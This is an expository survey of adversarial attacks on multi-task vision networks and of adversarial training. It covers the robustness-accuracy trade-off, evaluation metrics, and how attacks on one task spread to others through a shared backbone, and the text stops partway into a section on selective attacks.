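# Adversarial training of multi-task networks: robustness gained and clean accuracy lost across tasks

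## Networks with several tasks, attacks on them, and adversarial training

A multi-task network is a single neural network that produces outputs for several tasks from the same input. Engineers use these networks in machines that need several kinds of information about one scene, such as robots and self-driving cars. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker computes a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, to make the output wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked inputs. Most research on this defence concerns networks with one task. In a multi-task network, one altered image can make all the outputs wrong, and a defence that protects one output may do little for another.

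### One backbone, several heads

A driving network might produce two outputs from one camera image. A semantic segmentation labels each pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, and a depth map estimates each pixel's distance from the camera. Most of the network's layers serve both tasks. These layers, called the shared backbone or shared encoder, turn the image into numerical features. Two smaller groups of layers, called heads or decoders, then use the same features, one to compute the labels and the other to compute the distances.

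*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a shared backbone with a separate head for each task as a common approach to multi-task learning, and one that carmakers' perception systems may use. Much of its appeal is that it needs fewer parameters. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), three separate networks for three indoor tasks had 63.83 million parameters in total, while one network with a fully shared backbone had 21.28 million. The backbone can also be most of the network. In one street-scene model from *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the backbone had 93 layers and each head had 13. Any disturbance that survives the backbone reaches every head, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*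 (2021) reports that attacks on one task of a driving network affected the others.

To train the network, developers need one number to minimise. Each task has a loss, which measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. Write $F$ for the backbone, $D_c$ for the head of task $c$, $x$ for the image and $y_c$ for the correct answer. The loss of task $c$ is

$$L_c(x, y_c) = \ell_c\big(D_c(F(x)),\, y_c\big)$$

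For segmentation, $\ell_c$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. For depth it is often the average absolute difference between estimated and true distance. The joint loss is a weighted sum, which for the driving network has two terms:

$$L(x, y) = \lambda_{seg} L_{seg}(x, y_{seg}) + \lambda_{dep} L_{dep}(x, y_{dep})$$

Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers $L$. The segmentation and depth losses each affect only their own task's head and the shared backbone. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much each task influences the backbone. Because the losses have different units, equal weights may not give the tasks equal influence. Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and, in some models, gave the auxiliary task (a task added in training to help the main one) a weight of 0.001.

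### Attacks within a budget

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, with its size capped by the perturbation budget ε, and does not change the network. Most experiments on multi-task networks measure size by the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and parameters and can therefore compute its gradients.

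A single-task attack maximises the loss of one task. Against the driving network's segmentation, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{seg}(x + \delta,\, y_{seg})$$

A multi-task attack maximises a combination of losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_c w_c\, L_c(x + \delta,\, y_c)$$

The targeted task is the one whose loss the attacker tries to raise. (A "targeted attack" is different: it forces one particular wrong label.) Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, connect the single-task attack with an attacker who has access to or cares about one output, such as the colour of a traffic light. The multi-task attack fits a system that combines several outputs before it acts, where an error in one output might not be enough to change the action.

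The attacker chooses the weights $w_c$, which need not match the training weights $\lambda_c$. For example, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, use negative weights to damage one task while keeping the others intact.

The simplest way to look for a good $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

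The gradient here is taken with respect to the image, with the network's parameters held fixed, and gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. FGSM moves every colour value in that direction by the full budget, ε. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more, and the increase would be ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Tiny changes can have a large effect because this sum covers every colour value in the image. An image of 680 by 340 pixels, the size Mao and colleagues used for training on street scenes, has 693,600 of them. If the average absolute gradient were one millionth per intensity level, a budget of four levels would raise the loss by about 2.8.

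Real losses are not linear, so the direction that was best at the start soon stops being the best. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ returns any colour value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. With a budget of four levels and a step of one, a value that began at 120 can move between 116 and 124; if it is at 124 and the gradient points upward, it remains there. PGD usually begins from a random point within the budget. The number of steps varies widely between papers. With a budget of four levels, Mao and colleagues take five steps in their basic version and up to 100 in their strongest.

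The loss gradients of different tasks can have opposite signs. Suppose that for one colour value of a pixel, the segmentation gradient is +0.6 and the depth gradient is −0.2. An FGSM attack on segmentation raises the value, and an attack on depth lowers it. An attack on the plain sum of the losses also raises it, because the gradients add to +0.4, and this slightly reduces the depth loss. If segmentation has the larger gradients almost everywhere, an attack meant for both tasks is in practice an attack on segmentation. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem on indoor scenes, and their attack divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding the gradients.

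### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Madry and colleagues set out the standard form for image classifiers in 2018, and *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes the method as well established and effective in many other domains. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $i$ running over the training images, the problem is

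$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, they attack the current network, then update its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. They repeat the attack for every batch because a perturbation that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones. This takes much more compute than ordinary training, since each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass, and ten-step PGD therefore raises the number of passes per update from one to eleven. Adversarial training also often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *RobuMTL* (2026) describes this trade-off as harder to manage when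 tasks share features.

In a network with one task, the attack raises the same loss that the training lowers. With several tasks the two can come apart, and the developer has to choose which task losses the training attack should raise. Written out, the choice is a second set of weights:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_c a_c\, L_c(x_i + \delta,\, y_{i,c};\, \theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \sum_c \lambda_c\, L_c(x_i + \delta_i^*,\, y_{i,c};\, \theta)$$

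If $a_c = \lambda_c$ for every task, this is the ordinary min-max problem applied to the joint loss. If $a_{dep} = 0$, the driving network trains both heads on images perturbed to break segmentation. The depth head then receives perturbed features, but not the worst ones for depth. Experiments are needed to show whether training on them protects depth against an attack on depth. The answer probably depends on how similar the two tasks' gradients are.

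Researchers differ in which tasks they attack during training. Mao and colleagues train on two sets of attacked images, one that raises only the main task's loss and one that raises the main and auxiliary losses together. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacks only the main task but updates the network on all tasks' losses, using both clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues train five versions of the same network: three with attacks on a single task each, one with an attack on the summed losses, and one with their balanced attack.

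### Measuring the damage

Segmentation papers mostly report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, such as road, the intersection is the set of pixels labeled road in both the network's output and the correct answer, and the union is the set labeled road in at least one of them. If the intersection has 70 pixels and the union has 100, the score for road is 70%. The mIoU is the mean of these scores over all classes, and higher is better. Depth error is usually the average absolute difference between estimated and true depth. Many indoor datasets add a third task, estimating surface normals, which are the directions that visible surfaces face. The error for this task is the average angle between the estimated and true directions. For both depth and surface normals, lower error is better.

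Nobody can average a percentage, a distance and an angle directly. The common solution is to express each change as a share of the clean value, with the sign arranged so that a positive number always means damage. For the driving network the calculation might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 60 | 42 | 18/60 = 30% |
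| Depth, average error | 0.50 m | 0.75 m | 0.25/0.50 = 50% |
| Average | | | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues average each task's metrics before averaging across tasks, so a task with more metrics does not get more weight. They call the result "average relative performance", but a higher figure means more damage, so "average relative loss of performance" is a clearer name.

Depth can dominate the average, because a depth error can grow without limit while an mIoU can lose at most 100% of its value. Dividing by the clean value is a bigger problem for judging defences. Suppose adversarial training lowers the driving network's clean mIoU from 60 to 45, and an attack then lowers it to 40.5. The relative loss is only 10%, against 30% for the undefended network, but the defended network scores lower on both attacked images (40.5 against 42) and clean ones (45 against 60). A relative figure should always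 come with the absolute scores.

Relative figures from different papers may not be comparable either. In their 2021 paper, Ghamizi and colleagues compute the relative increase in error for each image, and define segmentation error as one minus the intersection over union (IoU). If an image's IoU falls from 60% to 42%, its error rises from 0.40 to 0.58. This is a 45% increase in error, while the table above gives a 30% loss.

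### The same ε on different scales

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and some papers state the budget on that scale. Mao and colleagues use budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states that changes become noticeable on a screen at around 8. Other papers rescale the image to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 equals 8 on the original scale. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) treats the 0-to-1 scale as standard and converts the budget when a model takes inputs on another scale.

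When inputs run from −1 to 1, the range is twice as wide as from 0 to 1, so one intensity level is 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 is only four levels. Guo and colleagues use this scale. The first version of their paper equates budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 with changes of 1, 2 and 4 "pixels", by which they evidently mean intensity levels, since the attack may alter every pixel. Their result at 8/255 is not directly comparable with another paper's result at 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the attack has twice the budget. An $L_\infty$ budget in intensity levels is ε times 255, divided by the width of the input range. This conversion does not work for $L_2$ budgets, which limit the overall length of the perturbation and let some pixels change much more than others.

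### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Robust accuracy, meaning performance on attacked inputs, depends on the attack used. Robustness is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget, but an experiment only includes the worst one its attack found. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack leaves it far too high. One undefended segmentation network tested by Mao and colleagues kept an mIoU of 26.35 under FGSM but 10.15 under 100-step PGD with the same budget. A score of 26 under FGSM alone would therefore be little evidence that a defended network was robust.

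Taking more steps does not always solve this problem. Some defences make the gradient a poor guide to harmful perturbations without removing them, which is called gradient masking. For example, the loss might be almost flat right around the image but climb steeply two intensity levels away. The gradient at the image is then close to zero and its sign is mostly noise, so PGD can fail even though a damaging image lies well within the budget. Ghamizi and colleagues suspected masking in a multi-task network because adjusting the task weights helped a great deal against PGD, but stronger attacks removed the benefit.

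One of those stronger attacks was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so that a badly chosen step size cannot make the defence look stronger than it is. It is also part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020 as a common test for classifiers. One attack in the set uses random search instead of gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. Studies of multi-task networks do not always use the whole set. The results that Zhang and colleagues label "AutoAttack" appear to come from Auto-PGD alone.

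No fixed test suits every defence, so researchers also design adaptive attacks around the particular defence they are testing. Ghamizi and colleagues built one against the reweighted networks that adjusts, at every step, which tasks it attacks and how much weight it gives each task's gradient. As another example, suppose the driving system raises an alarm whenever its segmentation and depth outputs place an object in different locations. An ordinary attack on segmentation would probably trigger the alarm. An adaptive attacker would add a term for agreement to the loss and look for a perturbation that makes both outputs wrong in the same way.

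## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.57% clean accuracy and 41.93% robust accuracy. Using half clean and half attacked images in each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

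Researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls. Some think the loss is unavoidable with any training method because accuracy and robustness depend on different features of the image. Others blame limited data and imperfect training methods. The cause also matters for multi-task networks, because when the shared backbone stops computing a feature, every head loses access to it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

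Tsipras and colleagues built a simple model in which the cost is provably unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the average is at least four standard deviations from its mean, so it matches the label 99.997% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

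An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.08$ has far too little to change the sign of $x_1$, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move every weak feature by 0.08 against the label, which shifts their mean from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.997% of the time.

A cleverer combination of the features does not help. Consider the inputs on which $x_1$ and the weak average disagree. On clean data this happens when $x_1$ is wrong (5% of inputs), and the classifier should follow the average. On attacked data it happens when $x_1$ is right (95% of inputs), and the classifier should follow $x_1$. The attacked weak features have exactly the distribution that clean ones have for the opposite label, so nothing in the input distinguishes the two situations. Suppose the classifier follows $x_1$ in a share $q$ of disagreements. Ignoring the 0.003%, it is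 wrong on $0.05q$ of clean inputs and right on $0.95q$ of attacked inputs:

| Share of disagreements in which it follows $x_1$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 76% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

The general theorem says that if $x_1$ is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. When $p = 0.95$, each point of clean accuracy given up raises this limit by 19 points. The limit holds however complex the classifier is and however much data it is trained on.

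Adversarial training produces the classifier in the last row of the table. In a linear classifier, a weight $w$ on a weak feature adds $0.04w$ to the correct label's score on average, but it also lets the attacker subtract $0.08w$, so the best weight under attack is zero. A weight $w$ on $x_1$ adds $0.90w$ on average, and the attacker can still subtract only $0.08w$, so the classifier keeps using $x_1$.

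Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They also used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

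### TRADES and its weighting parameter

If there is a trade-off, a developer may want to choose a point on it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method for this, called TRADES. It starts from a simple identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can carry them across. TRADES has one loss term for each:

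$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on the worst perturbed version of it. Unlike the loss in standard adversarial training, the second term does not use the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The parameter $\beta$ ($1/\lambda$ in the original paper) sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy. When $\beta$ is near zero, the method is almost the same as ordinary training. When it is very large, training may minimise the loss by making the network give the same answer for every input, which would make it perfectly stable but mostly useless.

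On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack, the parameter had this effect:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off gets worse as $\beta$ increases. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 gained about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained only 1.1. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of $\beta$. The drop in clean accuracy clearly depends on the task, which is a reason to expect it to differ between heads of one network.

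### Is the cost unavoidable?

The Tsipras model proves that a trade-off can exist, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not resemble the model, because their classes are well separated. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the classes in the other three datasets they examined were also separated by more than twice the budget.

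A classifier can in principle be both robust and accurate if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. A perturbation of size $r$ or less leaves the image within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from all the others, so the classification stays correct. This result does not apply to the Tsipras model because its weak features follow normal distributions, which overlap everywhere.

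However, the theorem requires the full classes to be separated, including images nobody has collected, and the measurements cover only a sample. This difference is crucial in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a sample of any realistic size from the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, two points with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, when the budget is 0.08. The sample would pass the separation test, but no classifier for that distribution is both highly accurate and robust. Separation in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable.

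Yang and colleagues' evidence about training methods is more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.51% on the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for ordinary training. The gap in robust accuracy was 50 points. The network evidently has the capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but this doesn't generalize to new ones. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 46.63% to 49.01% and clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43%, still more than seven points below ordinary training.

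*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how limited data could make adversarial training reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Its example is a linear model with three parameters, fitted by choosing the smallest parameters that match the data. The true values of the first two are 1 and 0, but the original data give no information about either, so the fit sets both to 0. Adding one correctly labelled perturbed example that reveals only their sum changes both to 0.5. This improves the first parameter but worsens the second, which was exactly right. If the inputs' variance is ten times as large along the second direction as along the first, the squared error on clean data rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The error rises because there are too few examples to determine both parameters.

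The remedy they study is robust self-training. Developers train an ordinary network, use it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then train a robust network on both sets. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the cost entirely. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

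| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Both accuracies improved, which would be impossible if adversarial training had already reached the limit. But ordinary training also benefits from the extra images. When both methods used them, the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. For image rotations and shifts, training against the worst of ten random transformations slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

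The two camps also report different effects of dataset size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as labelled data increased. Both findings could be right. Min and colleagues (2020), whose work Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, proved that with small perturbations the gap in clean accuracy can first grow and then shrink to nothing as data increases, while with large perturbations it remains even with infinite data.

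Researchers also disagree about what human vision implies for the trade-off. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that humans recognise images despite imperceptible perturbations, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat humans on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that humans ignore. If so, a robust classifier could match human accuracy, but the last few points of accuracy above that level may still depend on the fragile features.

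Theorists have not settled whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that with unrestricted classifiers, the robust decision boundary lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the most accurate one, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if that boundary is smooth. They contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers and describe the Tsipras result as limited to linear ones, although its main theorem covers all classifiers. The results do not conflict, because the constant depends on the data and can be large when many inputs lie near the boundary. The version for finite data also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which is infeasible for images with thousands of colour values. *Adversarially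 Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) instead proves that in its simplified setting, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

In the experiments, better data and training remove a large part of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown that they can remove all of it.

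### Single-task accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that succeeds, shows how far single-task classifiers have come. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026 (the TRADES model was trained for the almost identical budget of 0.031):

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
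| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the ordinary model's in the table, but the ordinary model is much smaller. A fairer comparison is with a robust entry that has the same architecture as the ordinary model, WideResNet-28-10, and was trained with 20 million synthetic images. It has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. This comparison still favors the robust network, because the ordinary one was trained without synthetic images.

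Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with ordinary networks of the same or the closest available architecture. On average, the robust models had 7.59 points lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points lower on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. The best robust ImageNet model had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of only 4/255, while the best ordinary model had 91.0% clean accuracy. The 62.12% may be too high because the model uses MeanSparse, and a stronger attack cut another MeanSparse model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%.

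More typical robust models do considerably worse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested other RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. Eleven of them had clean accuracies of about 70% to 79%, which fell to about 39% to 54% under AutoAttack. The same models appeared 2 to 6 points more robust under a 100-step PGD attack. Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has also slowed, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

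### An illustration with two heads

The Tsipras model has one task, but a second is easy to add. In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, the driving network makes only two yes-or-no predictions about a pixel: whether it shows road (segmentation) and whether it is nearer than 20 metres (depth). Segmentation can use the features described above, one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. Depth has its own strong feature, which is right 97% of the time, and the weak features contain no information about depth. The attacker has the same budget of 0.08.

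| Shared backbone | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, attacked | Depth, clean | Depth, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weak features | 99.997% | 0.003% | 97% | 97% |
| Drops the weak features | 95% | 95% | 97% | 97% |

If adversarial training makes the backbone drop the weak features, segmentation loses about five points of clean accuracy and depth loses none. Averaging over the two tasks would show a decrease of about 2.5%, which doesn't match the result for either task. If depth had also relied on the weak features, it would have lost accuracy too, even if the training attacks had raised only the segmentation loss.

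The choice of training attack also matters. Suppose the developer attacks only depth. The weak features do not affect the depth output, so the gradient of the depth loss with respect to them is zero and the attack does not change them. Segmentation is therefore trained on clean weak features and learns to rely on them. Its clean accuracy stays at 99.997%, but an attack on segmentation can still reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

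Real backbones mix information for several tasks in the same features, and they can compute features that a given head doesn't use. Researchers therefore have to measure how much clean accuracy each task loses, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did on indoor scenes.

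## What an attack on one task does to the others

In an undefended network, an attack on one task usually damages all of them. Guo and colleagues measured the damage on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor photographs with correct answers for segmentation, depth and surface normals. They attacked one task at a time with PGD, at a budget of 8/255 on their scale, which is four intensity levels:

| Task attacked | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth error | Surface normals, error |
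|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41° |
| Segmentation | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23° |
| Depth | 14.58 | 240.52 | 41.16° |
| Surface normals | 18.91 | 93.36 | 68.05° |

The attack on segmentation did not use the depth loss, but it nearly doubled the depth error. The attack on depth harmed segmentation almost as much as the attack on segmentation did. With half the budget, the attack on segmentation still lowered segmentation mIoU to 17.04 and raised the depth error by 57%.

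The pattern was similar on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The tasks were segmentation, part segmentation (labelling the parts of objects) and disparity (the shift between the left and right camera images, used to compute distance). Attacking segmentation lowered its mIoU from 54.20 to 11.31, lowered the part segmentation score from 51.82 to 19.24 and doubled the disparity error.

### Why the damage spreads

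The chain rule explains much of this. In the notation used earlier, the gradient of task $c$ with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L_c = J_F(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_F L_c$$

where $J_F(x)$ is the matrix of the backbone's derivatives, which describes how each feature responds to each colour value. The second factor differs between tasks, but the first is the same for all of them. If some pattern of small changes to the image has a large effect on the features, it will probably appear in every task's gradient.

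How far the damage spreads depends on how often the gradients agree. If $g_j$ is a task's gradient at colour value $j$, an FGSM attack on segmentation changes the depth loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{dep} \approx \varepsilon \sum_j \mathrm{sign}\big(g_j^{seg}\big)\, g_j^{dep}$$

Suppose that all the depth gradients have the same size, and that their signs match those of the segmentation gradients at 60% of the colour values. An attack on segmentation then raises the depth loss at those values and lowers it at the other 40%. The net increase is 20% of what a direct attack on depth would cause. If the signs matched at only half the values, the increases and decreases would cancel out.

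### Transferability and the degree of sharing

Zhang and colleagues measured how the spread depends on the number of layers that tasks share. They define the transferability of an attack on task $x$ as the damage to the other tasks divided by the damage to $x$, averaged over the other $n-1$ tasks:

$$T_x = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{y \ne x} \frac{D_y}{D_x}$$

$D$ is a task's relative loss of performance. The six NYUv2 models attacked with Auto-PGD ranged from three separate networks, one per task, to a single network with a fully shared backbone. Transferability rose with the degree of sharing, whichever of the three tasks was targeted.

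The ratio alone doesn't reveal whether the other tasks suffered more or the targeted task suffered less. But Zhang and colleagues also report the average damage over all three tasks, $A$, at a budget of 8. If the ratios come from the same budget, the damage to the targeted task is $D_x = 3A/(1+2T_x)$, which gives these approximate figures:

| Task attacked | Model | Transferability | Damage to this task | Average damage to the other two |
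|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Separate | 0.02 | 89% | 2% |
| Segmentation | Fully shared | 0.46 | 88% | 41% |
| Depth | Separate | 0.08 | 196% | 16% |
| Depth | Fully shared | 0.15 | 308% | 46% |
| Surface normals | Separate | 0.17 | 53% | 9% |
| Surface normals | Fully shared | 0.53 | 101% | 54% |

When the attack targeted segmentation, sharing did not change the damage to segmentation itself, so the whole increase in transferability came from damage to the other tasks. Sharing did make depth and normals easier to damage when they were the targets.

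In the fully shared network, an attack on depth did slightly more damage to the other tasks than an attack on segmentation, although its transferability was much lower (0.15 against 0.46). The ratio is low because it divides by the damage to depth itself, which is very large. The results of Guo and colleagues on NYUv2 show the same pattern. By the same definition, transferability is 0.15 for attacks on depth, 0.50 for normals and 0.94 for segmentation, although the average damage to the other two tasks was 72%, 95% and 74%. Transferability is therefore useful for comparing attacks on the same task in different networks, but not for comparing attacks on different tasks.

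### Does sharing make a network less robust?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing can undermine robustness because attacks transfer more easily. Their experiments support this on NYUv2 but not on Tiny-Taskonomy, a set of indoor images on which they trained networks for five tasks (segmentation, normals, depth, keypoints and edges). Under the strongest version of the balanced attack, average damage on NYUv2 rose from 88.53% for separate networks to 119.22% for a fully shared one, while on Tiny-Taskonomy it fell from 274.17% to 196.07%.

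The balanced attack was not always the most harmful one, however. In the fully shared NYUv2 network, attacking depth alone caused more average damage (133.54%). A better comparison therefore takes the most damaging attack on each model:

| Dataset | Separate networks | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 89% | 94% to 137% | 134% |
| Tiny-Taskonomy | 282% | 232% to 266% | 231% |

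The results on the two datasets were opposite. On NYUv2, attacks harmed the separate networks less than they harmed any of the 24 models with some sharing. On Taskonomy, attacks harmed the separate networks the most of the 15 models and the fully shared network the least. Halving the attack budget to 4 did not reverse the result on either dataset.

One possible reason is that a single task dominates the Taskonomy average. In the separate networks, attacking segmentation alone produced average damage of 248% across five tasks, or 1,240 percentage points in total. Nearly all of that must have been to segmentation, because the attack could harm the other four networks only by chance. The Taskonomy figures also measure the relative increase in each task's loss instead of an error or an mIoU. If sharing raised the clean segmentation loss, the same absolute increase under attack would be a smaller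 percentage. The way damage is measured could therefore partly explain the fall from 282% to 231%.

The amount of sharing also predicts the damage poorly. Three of the NYUv2 models had 63.60 million parameters each, only 0.23 million fewer than the separate networks, so their tasks must have shared very few parameters. Their worst-case damage was 94%, 110% and 119%, compared with 89% for the separate networks. The damage may depend on which tasks share layers, but the differences might also come from chance in training. Distinguishing these explanations would require several training runs of each design.

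On both datasets, sharing increased the overall damage done by some single-task attacks. On Taskonomy, the average damage from a PGD attack on normals rose from 23% with separate networks to 78% with full sharing. Attacks on keypoints and edges also did more damage, while attacks on segmentation and depth did slightly less. Sharing therefore helps an attacker who is limited to one minor output, but it may not help one who can choose the most harmful target.

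### Damaging one task and sparing the rest

An attacker may prefer the damage not to spread. If a car's depth map and lane markings fail at the same time as its segmentation, the fault is easier to notice. Guo and colleagues designed a selective attack for this purpose. For a targeted task $t$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_t(x+\delta,\, y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i(x+\delta,\, y_i) \le L_i(x,\, y_i) \;\text{ for every } i \ne t$$

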